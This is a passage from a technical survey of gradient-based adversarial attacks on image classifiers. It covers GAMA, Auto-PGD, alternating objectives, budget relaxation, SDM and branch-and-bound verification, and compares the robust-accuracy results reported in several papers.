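The squared distance grows with any change in the output, including a rise in confidence in the correct label. The true class's weight in the full gradient is $-1 + 2\lambda\,(p_y(x') - p_y(x))$. At $\lambda = 50$, this weight turns positive once the true class's probability has risen by more than one percentage point, and the attack then pushes that probability further up. If the true class starts at a probability of 0.6, a rise of about 0.04 in its logit is enough. Tashiro and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.38 between the logits of two random starts, so the initial noise could well cause such a rise on some pictures. The attack then has 75 steps without the added term, during which it can recover.

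With only two classes, the added term cannot contribute a new direction, because one probability is always 1 minus the other. It can only reverse the margin's gradient or strengthen it, and strengthening it makes no difference to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. Any benefit must therefore come from how the term divides its weight among several wrong classes.

The added term helps slightly in the one-dimensional trap with three classes. From a uniform random start, with $\lambda = 50$ and GAMA's large first step, it lowers the margin's failure rate from about 61% to about 52%. The term pushes the search away from $d = 0$ on both sides, so more of the starts on the left move towards the adversarial example. With GAMA's own noise, the search starts at one end of the interval or the other and fails half the time with or without the term.

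The added term also only reweights the same $\nabla_x p_i$ that the margin uses, whereas a surrogate brings in gradients from another network. GAMA therefore has no better direction to step in where all of the target's gradients vanish or mislead.

### Graduated optimisation

Sriramanan and colleagues motivate the falling weight by graduated optimisation, a family of methods that first maximise a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually restore the original. They illustrate it with a function of one variable,

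$$g(u) = 1 - u(u-2)(u+1)^2 + \lambda (u+2)^2 ,$$

and lower $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 during the search.

Without the added term, the slope is $-2(u+1)(2u^2 - 2u - 1)$. The function has a local maximum of 1 at $u = -1$ and a global maximum of 5.85 at $u \approx 1.37$, with a valley between them at $u \approx -0.37$. A search with small steps that starts to the left of the valley ends at $u = -1$.

The added term contributes $2\lambda(u+2)$ to the slope, which is positive for $u > -2$. The maxima are where the total slope is zero.

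| $\lambda$ | Poor maximum | Best maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | −0.88 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.55 |
| 1 | none | 1.70 |

The poor maximum and the valley merge and disappear once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.33. A search that starts at −2 with $\lambda = 1$ therefore climbs to about 1.70, and as $\lambda$ falls, the maximum moves back to 1.37 and the search follows it. The valley reappears at about −0.75 and moves right to −0.37 as $\lambda$ continues to fall. If $\lambda$ falls too quickly, the search will still be to the left of the valley and will end at the poor maximum.

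The example works because the term measures distance from −2 and the best maximum is on the far side of the poor one, so moving away from −2 is always right until the search has passed the valley. If the term were $\lambda u^2$, which measures distance from a point between the two maxima, the poor maximum would remain at every value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it would be at about −1.27, and the valley would move from −0.37 to −0.26. Searches that start between −0.37 and −0.26, which would have reached the best maximum without the term, would then go to the poor one.

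An attacker cannot tell which of these cases a picture resembles. GAMA's added term also differs from $(u+2)^2$, whose slope keeps growing with distance. The term is the squared distance between two sets of probabilities, so it can never exceed 2, and it has whatever bumps and flat regions the network's output has. Sriramanan and colleagues cite a method by Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz that has a guarantee for a certain family of functions. The guarantee does not apply to GAMA, because that method averages the function over shrinking neighbourhoods and GAMA does not.

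The step size further weakens the comparison, because the attack jumps between corners of the perturbation budget instead of following a maximum as it shifts. GAMA starts with every pixel at an edge of its allowed range, and a step of $2\varepsilon$ either leaves a pixel there or moves it to the opposite edge. The search therefore stays on corners for its first 60 steps, except where pixels hit the limits of the valid range. The added term is active only during the first 25 of these steps.

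As evidence of smoothing, Sriramanan and colleagues plot the objective around an image for a network trained on one-step adversarial examples. The surface looks smoother at $\lambda = 25$ than with the margin alone. However, their own network trained this way kept only 0.38% accuracy after seven steps of PGD, so an ordinary attack already succeeds on it. One reviewer asked for analysis beyond surfaces around single examples.

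### Results on CIFAR-10

Sriramanan and colleagues compared attacks on ten adversarially trained networks. The table shows results for two of these networks, the published TRADES network and a ResNet-50 with Mądry's adversarial training. The attacks in the last two rows target the five most likely wrong classes in turn.

| Attack | Steps | TRADES | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 55.60% | 53.49% |
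| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 55.30% | 51.78% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 100 | 54.18% | 53.03% |
| FAB | 100 | 53.92% | 50.67% |
| GAMA | 100 | 53.29% | 50.04% |
| GAMA, five restarts | 500 | 53.17% | 49.81% |
| Margin, five target classes | 500 | 53.32% | 49.76% |
| GAMA, five target classes | 500 | 53.09% | 49.41% |

On all ten networks, a single run of GAMA lowered accuracy more than five restarts of either FAB or Auto-PGD with the DLR loss did. FAB also took about six times as long per run. In the same paper, AutoAttack left the TRADES network with 53.18% accuracy, only 0.11 percentage points lower than one run of GAMA did.

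Two reviewers were concerned about the ResNet-50 column because published attacks had already reduced the accuracy of "Madry's network" to about 44%. These are probably different networks. The ResNet-50 comes from a later software library, and its figures aren't comparable with those for the network that Mądry's group released.

GAMA did about as well as targeting several classes. With 500 steps each, GAMA with five restarts was ahead on four of the ten networks, the targeted margin attack was ahead on five, and they tied on one. A single run of GAMA, with a fifth of the steps, was never more than 0.39 points behind the targeted attack and was slightly ahead on TRADES. Combining the two methods lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 0.40 points more than five restarts of GAMA did, so targeting finds some adversarial examples that guidance misses.

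Guidance should be most useful on datasets with many classes, because targeted attacks scale badly with the number of classes. The results on the first 1,000 ImageNet images only partly support this, since the combined attack with five target classes clearly beat plain GAMA there. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, though, one run of GAMA reduced the accuracy of a network trained with Mądry's method to 32.24%, compared with 32.98% for AutoAttack.

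GAMA missed many adversarial examples on some MNIST networks. A network with fast adversarial training kept 87.27% accuracy under GAMA but 79.02% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 79.66%. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute such gaps to complex loss surfaces that mask the true gradient direction. An attack that only reweights the target's own gradients cannot overcome this masking.

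The ten CIFAR-10 networks did not include Feature Scattering or a similar label-smoothed defence, so the comparison does not show whether GAMA can replace a surrogate against such defences.

### How much comes from the margin

The attack differs from PGD on the cross-entropy in several ways, and an ablation on the TRADES network introduces them one after another.

| Attack, single run of 100 steps | Accuracy | Change |
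|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | |
| PGD, margin on logits | 54.19% | −1.42 |
| PGD, margin on probabilities | 53.94% | −0.25 |
| The same with the added term | 53.73% | −0.21 |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% | −0.44 |

The margin accounts for 1.67 of the 2.32 points, or 72%. The added term accounts for 0.21 points, about 21 images. Sriramanan and colleagues say the noisy start improves the 100-step attack, so it presumably explains most of the change in the last row, although the table does not list what else changed. The reviewer who questioned the first step concluded that the added term helps "to a very limited extent".

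That may be slightly unfair, since the noise is supposed to make the added term work. The ablation has no run with the noise but without the term, so we can't tell whether the 0.44 points depend on both. Together they contribute 0.65 points.

A second experiment varied only the weight and its decay. The target was a ResNet-18 trained with the method that Sriramanan and colleagues developed alongside GAMA.

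| Weight $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 48.40% | 30.14% |
| 50, falling to 0 over 25 steps | 47.76% | 29.24% |
| 50, falling to 0 over 50 steps | 47.88% | 29.40% |
| 50, falling to 0 over all 100 steps | 50.64% | 32.22% |
| 100, falling to 0 over all 100 steps | 51.68% | 33.54% |

If all of these runs used the same noisy start, the added term accounts for 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the ImageNet subset, more than the first ablation suggests. But this network's training method uses the same squared distance, so the gain may not be typical. The gain on MNIST was only 0.06 points.

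The last two rows are stronger evidence for the decay. Keeping the added term until the end makes the attack more than two points weaker than omitting it entirely. The late, small steps need to maximise the margin, and an attack that still rewards distance will sometimes produce a large change in the probabilities that leaves the label correct.

Other work supports the probability margin more strongly than the added term. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this margin without the added term on 29 leading RobustBench models, using the same search procedure for each objective. The probability margin lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The average gain on ImageNet was 1.22 points, well above any gain from the added term in the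 ablations.

They derive the reason from the gradient:

$$\nabla_x (p_m - p_y) = p_m \nabla_x z_m - p_y \nabla_x z_y + (p_y - p_m) \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $m$ is the strongest wrong class. While the label is correct, $p_y - p_m$ is positive, so every other wrong class also gets a positive weight, $p_j(p_y - p_m)$. These weights shrink as the strongest rival catches up, and the search concentrates on that rival. The probability margin therefore already does some of what the added term is for. It keeps several classes in play at first and narrows the choice later, with no weight to tune. Its disadvantage is that very large logits can make its gradient vanish, as with the cross-entropy.

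Part of the added term's benefit might also come from changing the objective during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* switches between standard objectives that don't use the clean output, and reports a higher success rate than GAMA on most of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks it tests, with 100 steps and no restarts. Its analysis suggests that switching takes the search to more distant points. Replacing GAMA's added term with an unrelated objective for the first 25 steps would show how much the clean output itself contributes.

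### Short runs and training

The second version of GAMA replaces PGD's update with the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards a corner of the budget:

$$\delta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L .$$

The new perturbation is a weighted average of two allowed ones, so it needs no projection back into the budget. With the initial setting, $\gamma = 0.5$, each step moves halfway to the corner. After 100 steps on the TRADES network, this version left 53.38% accuracy, slightly more than the PGD version's 53.29%. After 10 steps, it was clearly the stronger attack, leaving 54.27% accuracy against the PGD version's 54.95%, and it almost matched 100 steps of PGD on the logit margin.

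The added term probably contributed little to this. In the 10-step runs, where Sriramanan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ constant, PGD on the probability margin left 54.87% accuracy without the term and 54.96% with it. They did not report results for the Frank-Wolfe method on the margin alone.

Short attacks are useful for adversarial training, and Sriramanan and colleagues found that guidance helped most when the attack took a single gradient step per image. Their method adds noise, takes one step on the cross-entropy plus the squared distance from the clean output, and trains the network to keep its output on the perturbed image close to its clean output. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they left the distance out of the attack but kept it in the training loss, accuracy fell to 44.21%. Guidance helped less with ten attack steps. Alternating guided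 and ordinary attacks in TRADES training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.75% to 49.62% on a ResNet-18, and only from 53.18% to 53.32% on a larger network. Sriramanan and colleagues explain that a one-step attack depends on its first gradient direction, while a longer attack can correct it in later steps.

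## Attacks that avoid poor optima without an auxiliary model

GAMA is one of several attacks that use only the target model. Others vary the step size, the class they aim for, the objective or, for a few steps, the perturbation budget. These attacks need no extra training, so an auxiliary model is worth training only if it helps find adversarial examples that they miss or speeds up the search.

### Auto-PGD: shorter steps from the best point

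Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein built for AutoAttack in 2020, adjusts its step size based on the search's progress. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and blends a quarter of the previous move into each new one. At fixed checkpoints, it either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints that matter come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87 and 93 steps, which leaves a long early phase for exploration.

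The step is halved if either condition holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective;
- the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. For example, if a search repeatedly increases the objective for three steps and loses the whole gain on the fourth, 75% of its steps are increases, but it makes no overall progress. After each halving of the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest objective so far and continues from there.

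Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The exceptions were mainly defences with masked gradients, on which the largest fixed step worked best. The table shows average robust accuracy across all the networks for Auto-PGD and for the version of PGD that was most often the best of the six.

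| Objective | PGD with momentum, step $\varepsilon/4$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The step rule gains 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing the cross-entropy with the margin improves PGD by 4.4 points with the same steps.

A better step rule can't correct an objective that leads the attack away from adversarial examples. In the one-dimensional trap, Auto-PGD moves from $d = 0$ to $d = 1$ on its first step. None of the points it visits has a better objective value than $d = 1$. Each time Auto-PGD halves its step size, it therefore returns to $d = 1$, which the model still labels correctly.

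### One wrong class at a time

The multi-targeted attack that Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019 gives each restart a different wrong class $t$ and maximises $z_t - z_y$. The attack rests on an identity:

$$\max_\delta \max_{i \ne y} (z_i - z_y) = \max_{i \ne y} \max_\delta (z_i - z_y).$$

The left side is the best margin within the budget. The right side is the best margin obtained by optimizing the perturbation for each wrong class separately and taking the best result. The two are equal for any network, so splitting the problem by class doesn't, in principle, weaken the attack. With a deep network, each separate search can still get stuck in a poor local optimum.

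The attack left 44.03% accuracy on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and 53.07% on the TRADES network, each within 0.01 points of AutoAttack's figure. Targeting did not help on Mądry's MNIST network, where the attack left 88.36% accuracy, slightly more than well-tuned PGD did. Gowal and colleagues also report that the usual settings for PGD (cross-entropy, sign steps and a fixed step of about $\varepsilon/10$) were suboptimal on every network and dataset they had tried in the previous year. A comparison with untuned PGD therefore makes almost any new attack look stronger than it is.

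### Alternating objectives

An attacker who doesn't know which objective suits a network can use several in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* divides the steps into equal stages and changes the objective at the start of each, keeping the perturbation from the previous stage. With 100 steps from the clean image and no restarts, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss, the DLR loss or both gave a stronger attack than any one of the combined objectives alone on all 25 networks tested.

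The paper also reports results for other ways of using the cross-entropy and the margin within the same 100 steps. Averaging these results over the 15 CIFAR-10 networks gives the following accuracies.

| Use of the 100 steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47% |
| Margin only | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of the two (better of two weightings) | 56.87% |
| 50 steps on margin, then 50 on cross-entropy | 56.20% |
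| Two separate runs of 50 steps, counting either success | 56.08% |
| 50 steps on cross-entropy, then 50 on margin | 55.80% |

Most of the gain comes from using both objectives. Two separate half-length runs, one with each objective, are 0.87 points better than the margin alone, and joining them into one run adds only 0.28. When the margin came first, the joined run was weaker than the two separate runs on all 15 networks. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy works better at the start because it raises several wrong classes at once, while the margin works better at the end because it concentrates on the strongest one.

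Switching from the margin loss to the DLR loss gained almost nothing, probably because the two formulas are similar. Alternating losses helped most on ImageNet, where switching from the cross-entropy loss to the margin loss lowered accuracy by an average of 2.08 points more than the better of those two losses alone.

### Enlarging the budget for a few steps

A search can also leave the budget temporarily, as long as it returns before the attack counts a success. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, built an attack on this idea. It first runs PGD to see which wrong classes look promising, then aims at them in turn for up to 150 steps each. The steps come in blocks of 30, and the step size $\alpha$ halves from one block to the next. Within each block:

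1. For the first 10 steps, clip the perturbation to $\varepsilon + \alpha$ instead of $\varepsilon$.
2. For the remaining steps, clip it to $\varepsilon$, except for one step two thirds of the way through, which clips it to $\varepsilon - \alpha$.
3. After every step, test a copy clipped to $\varepsilon$, and stop if the target mislabels it.

With a budget of 8/255, the first block allows changes of up to 12/255, the second 10/255 and the last 8.25/255.

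Temporarily loosening the limit can help in an image with many pixels, because moving some pixels outside their range can change the gradient at others. Those other pixels may then move to a different part of the budget and stay there when the limit tightens again. Loosening the limit would not help with a single pixel, because every point outside the budget clips back to its edge, which PGD can already reach.

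Pan and colleagues tested the attack on 105 networks from RobustBench, and it reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of them. In their ablation on three leading CIFAR-10 networks and three leading CIFAR-100 networks, relaxation to a larger budget lowered accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.27 points. Without relaxation, the attack came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on all six. The attack therefore needs relaxation to beat AutoAttack on those networks, but its speed comes from other choices, such as targeting few classes and restarting only on images that were close to being misclassified.

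The extra adversarial examples do not seem to be due to luck. On one network, the attack broke every picture that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. When Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 different random seeds, it failed on 10 of them every time.

The reported reduction in computation is less certain. On that network, the paper gives averages of 104 forward and 62 backward passes per picture, compared with 5,344 and 1,322 for AutoAttack. But the printed algorithm takes at least 150 backward passes on any picture that survives the attack, and 67.55% of the pictures survived, so the average should be at least 101. The code may stop early on some pictures, which could explain the lower figure. Even with 101 backward passes per picture, the attack would need about one-thirteenth as many as AutoAttack.

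### A high-loss point that fails

Liu and colleagues published Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) in May 2026. They designed it around the observation that a high cross-entropy does not guarantee a wrong label. They illustrate this with two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the logits they list.

| | First version | Second version |
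|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Predicted label | correct | wrong |
| Margin | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| DLR | −0.36 | 0.13 |

The probability lost by the true class is spread over nine other classes in the first version, but nearly all of it goes to one other class in the second.

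Finding a better optimum of the cross-entropy would not have helped here, because the first version already has a higher cross-entropy than the adversarial example. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy would therefore return to the first version rather than the adversarial example. The cross-entropy reached in the search was also far below 2.30, the value above which an error is guaranteed with ten classes. The margin and the DLR both correctly rank the adversarial example above the first version.

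To estimate how common the problem is, Liu and colleagues collected images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded, and compared the cross-entropy at the two end points. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, and PGD's end points had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average. Across their settings, they estimate that the problem affects 1.5% to 3% of images. But they report only average differences, so PGD may have ended at the lower cross-entropy on some of these images, which would make those cases ordinary poor optima.

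SDM failed on 20 of the 190 pictures. This comparison favours SDM, because PGD had already failed on all 190, and any sufficiently different attack would succeed on some of them.

### Cycles, stages and steps

SDM uses PGD's update with a fixed step size and changes the objective on a schedule. A run is divided into cycles of five stages, and all steps within a stage use the same objective. A 100-step run has two cycles with ten steps per stage, and a 10-step run has one cycle with two steps per stage. Each stage starts from the point where the previous stage ended.

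Write $p_m$ for the probability of the strongest wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ for the $n$-th largest probability of all. While the picture is still correctly labelled, the two objectives are

$$L_1 = -p_y, \qquad L_n = \frac{p_m - p_y}{p_m - p_{(n)} + 10^{-10}} \quad (n = 2, \dots, 5).$$

The first only pushes the true class down. The second, which Liu and colleagues call the directional probability difference ratio, rises when the true class's lead shrinks or when the gap between the strongest wrong class and the $n$-th-ranked class grows. Its denominator changes once the predicted label is wrong, so the ratio keeps pushing the $n$-th class down.

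Apart from rounding, the first stage takes the same steps as PGD on the cross-entropy. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, which is positive, and the update uses only the gradient's signs.

In the second stage, the second-place class is the strongest wrong class, so the denominator is the constant $10^{-10}$ and the objective is the probability margin up to a constant factor. Xie and colleagues tested this margin as an objective, and GAMA uses it with an added term.

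For the third stage, let $a = p_y - p_m$ be the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class, and $b = p_m - p_{(3)}$ the strongest wrong class's lead over the third-placed class. SDM maximises $-a/b$. The DLR formula with probabilities in place of logits is $-a/(a+b)$, which rises whenever $-a/b$ does, so the two give the same gradient signs. The fourth stage replaces the third-placed class with the fourth, and the fifth stage replaces it with the fifth.

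SDM can therefore be read as alternating between the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, with two further stages added. It computes the margin and DLR losses on probabilities. The 2022 paper on alternating objectives used the same three losses in the same order, but on logits. Liu and colleagues did not include that attack among their baselines, so their results don't show how much the new stages add to it.

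The ratio changes how much weight each class gets. In the first version of the example picture, the third-placed class has a probability of 9.83%. For every unit of weight the third stage puts on lowering the true class, it puts 1.96 on raising the strongest wrong class and 0.96 on lowering the third-placed class. The probability margin puts equal weight on lowering the true class and raising the strongest wrong class, and none on the third-placed class. The extra weight on raising the strongest wrong class should help where the true class's gradient is misleading, as on the defences with imbalanced gradients.

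The later stages matter most in short runs. With 10 steps in total, five stages of two steps succeeded on 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points more images than two stages of five steps, depending on the network. With 50 steps, the schedules that Liu and colleagues tried differed by at most 0.1 points. They chose the schedules by experiment and call this SDM's main limitation, because a new architecture or dataset may need different ones.

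The algorithm as printed returns the last point of the run. Each new cycle begins by lowering the true class's probability again, which could turn a wrong label back into a correct one, so an implementation should store the first misclassified point.

### How much SDM gains

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-34 misclassifies under each attack, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. MART, HAT and LOAT are later variants of adversarial training. PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and SDM ran for 500 steps, and Auto-PGD ran for ten restarts of 50 steps each.

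| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% |

Against standard adversarial training, SDM's success rate was 2.24 percentage points higher than PGD's and 1.51 points higher than Auto-PGD's. Liu and colleagues also compared which pictures each attack broke, and their counts imply that SDM missed almost none of those broken by PGD or Auto-PGD.

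Much of SDM's gain over PGD again comes from using more than one objective. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack each broke images that the other missed, and together they broke 58.12%. This accounts for 1.57 points of SDM's 2.24-point gain, although the pair used twice as many steps.

On the other three defences, SDM leads Auto-PGD by about five points but leads Carlini and Wagner's attack by only 0.7 to 2.3. Auto-PGD's results follow PGD's so closely that it probably used the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss would have been a stronger baseline.

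SDM's clearest advantage is its speed. On the network with standard adversarial training, it succeeded on 56.87% of the images in 10 steps, more than PGD did in 500. In 20 steps it succeeded on 58.34%, more than Auto-PGD did with ten restarts. Each step takes only slightly longer than a PGD step, because sorting the class probabilities takes very little time compared with running the network.

Across eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, SDM was on average 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack and used 15% to 20% of the computation. On Swin-L, a large ImageNet transformer, AutoAttack reached a success rate of 70.52% in 112 hours, and SDM reached 70.31% in about 3 hours. On the eight smaller networks, replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack made the ensemble 0.41 points stronger on average.

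In the paper's own figures, Auto-PGD was stronger than SDM on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above. This contradicts the paper's claim that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget.

| Budget | Auto-PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.81% | 33.21% |
| 8/255 | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| 12/255 | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| 16/255 | 92.93% | 92.63% |
| 20/255 | 98.27% | 97.92% |
| 24/255 | 99.60% | 99.46% |

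On CIFAR-100, Auto-PGD took the lead by 0.02 points at a budget of 20/255. A likely reason is that a larger budget lets the cross-entropy rise past the level that guarantees an error, so the mismatch that SDM was designed to avoid mostly disappears. The reversal has little effect on evaluations at the usual 8/255.

### Searching for an attack automatically

If the best objective and step rule depend on the network, a program can search for them. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, defined a space of attacks with three parts: changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer; the attack algorithm and its settings; and the objective. The search then works as follows:

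1. Choose the change to the network that helps Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy most.
2. Propose 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and objective, and try each on 100 pictures.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of pictures and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Remove the pictures that this attack breaks, and repeat from step 2 until there are three attacks in sequence.

The resulting attacks broke 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. Most of these 10 defences reject suspicious inputs, add randomness or obscure their gradients. The largest gap was on a defence with a detector, which had 77.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 26.87% when Yao and colleagues allowed a sequence of eight attacks.

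On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search's attacks left accuracy within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's, and all of them were variations of Auto-PGD. On Feature Scattering, the search did slightly worse than AutoAttack, leaving 37.11% accuracy compared with 36.74%, and took 726 minutes compared with 381. So a wide choice of standard components did not reveal a large set of adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed there. However, the search can only combine the components its designers included, and none of those was an attack guided by an auxiliary model.

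The chosen attacks used cross-entropy less often than the DLR loss or the hinge loss, which is related to the margin. Yao and colleagues see this as a reason not to use cross-entropy by default in evaluations.

### What the attacks need, and whether they can be ranked

The table compares what each attack needs besides the target model and how much computation it uses on an image when the attack fails. One pass means a forward and a backward pass through a full network.

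| Attack | Needs besides the target | Passes per surviving picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, one run | nothing | 100 |
| Alternating objectives | nothing | 100 |
| SDM | a schedule of stages | 10 to 1,000 |
| Budget relaxation | nothing | at least 150 |
| Multi-targeted, nine classes, 100 steps each | nothing | 900 |
| Guided by a second network, 50 steps | a trained surrogate | 100 |
| Diversified starts with a learned rule | a trained optimiser | 2,000 |
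| LAFEAT, smaller version | a classifier on a hidden layer | 6,000 |

Guidance from a second network takes little computation per image but requires by far the most setup. LAFEAT's classifier needs little training, but its full attack takes a long time to run. Alternation and SDM need neither extensive setup nor long runs, and they are easy to add to existing PGD code, so they make better baselines for a guided attack than PGD on the cross-entropy.

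Few experiments compare these attacks directly with surrogate-guided ones. Alternation beat GAMA on most networks when both attacks had the same number of steps and the same step schedule, but all except one of the gaps were at most 0.2 points, and GAMA uses no second network. Naseer and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with and without a surrogate on Feature Scattering, where guidance beat the untargeted DLR loss. None of the experiments described here with alternation, budget relaxation or SDM includes a surrogate-guided attack.

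Ranking the attacks by figures from different papers is unreliable, even when the network is the same. On the TRADES network, alternating objectives left 53.41% accuracy and LAFEAT left 52.98%. The 0.43-point difference could come from LAFEAT's use of a hidden layer or from its being allowed 60 times as many steps. Budget relaxation and alternating objectives appear to have been tested on the same four CIFAR-10 networks. Relaxation left 0.32 to 0.57 points less accuracy on these, but it also had more steps and could restart. SDM's CIFAR results can't be compared with those of the other attacks because Liu and colleagues trained the networks themselves.

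## How to tell whether an attack has missed an adversarial example

Even a fair ranking of attacks shows only which one finds the most adversarial examples. All of them could miss the same ones, and an accuracy figure doesn't show how many.

On a small network, complete verification can directly test whether an attack has missed an adversarial example. Given an image, a perturbation budget and enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Running it on the images for which PGD found no adversarial example shows how many of them have one.

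### How complete verification works

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the true class's smallest lead over a given rival is then a linear program, which computers can solve exactly, and a negative lead means there is an adversarial example.

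A mixed-integer program covers all the states at once. Take a unit with input $a$ and output $b$, and suppose that within the budget $a$ always lies between $a_{\min} < 0$ and $a_{\max} > 0$. A switch $s$, equal to 0 or 1, describes its state:

$$b \ge 0, \qquad b \ge a, \qquad b \le a_{\max}\, s, \qquad b \le a - a_{\min}(1-s).$$

With $s = 0$ these conditions force $b = 0$, and with $s = 1$ they force $b = a$. A network with $N$ such units has $2^N$ combinations of switch settings, too many to try one by one.

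Branch and bound avoids checking most combinations of on and off units. It lets every on/off switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the rival class. If this bound is positive, no perturbation within the budget can make the network choose the rival class. Otherwise, the method picks a unit, splits the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case the same way.

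Suppose that a perturbation $d$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the true class's lead is

$$1.2 + 3\max(0, d) - 2\max(0, d + 0.5).$$

The smallest lead is 0.2, at $d = 0$. With loose switches, the second unit's output at $d = 0$ can be as high as 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the first bound is $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists. Splitting the problem by whether that unit is on or off gives two positive bounds, which prove the picture safe. The lead is 1.2 throughout when the unit is off and at least 0.2 when it is on. PGD would also end near $d = 0$ with a correct label, but it could not rule out a better point elsewhere. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the "on" half would return $d = 0$ as an adversarial example, with a lead of −0.1.

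### What strong attacks missed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turned this method into an attack. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied surrogates.) They first ran three attacks on eight small networks, using all 10,000 test pictures: PGD aimed at each wrong class, PGD with diversified starts, and AutoAttack. Each version of PGD had 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. A verifier then tried to prove safe the pictures that withstood all three. They ran their new attack, BaB-Attack, on those the verifier could not settle.

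| Network | Budget | Proved safe | Broken by the three attacks | Unsettled | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |
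| G, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5,015 | 1,071 | 0 | – |
| H, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2,243 | 463 | 1 | – |

On network G, the three attacks together missed no pictures. On network A, they missed between 20 and 47, so their estimate of 82.18% robust accuracy was 0.20 to 0.47 percentage points too high. On network F, they missed between 26 and 1,207.

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 unsettled pictures on the first six networks. A general-purpose mixed-integer solver found them for 56, with the same time limit of one hour per picture. The 3,112 pictures where BaB-Attack failed may be safe or may have adversarial examples that it missed. These counts also understate how many adversarial examples PGD misses in ordinary use, where it rarely gets 500 restarts.

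BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel, both using a pool of near misses from earlier attacks:

1. From the top, it fixes the states of eight more units at a time, bounds all 256 combinations on a graphics processor, discards those with a positive bound and favours those with the most negative one.
2. It passes the most promising branches to a mixed-integer solver, after also fixing the units whose state is the same in all the near misses.
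3. From the bottom, it starts at one near miss, frees only the units whose states differ between near misses, and lets the solver find the best point under those conditions.

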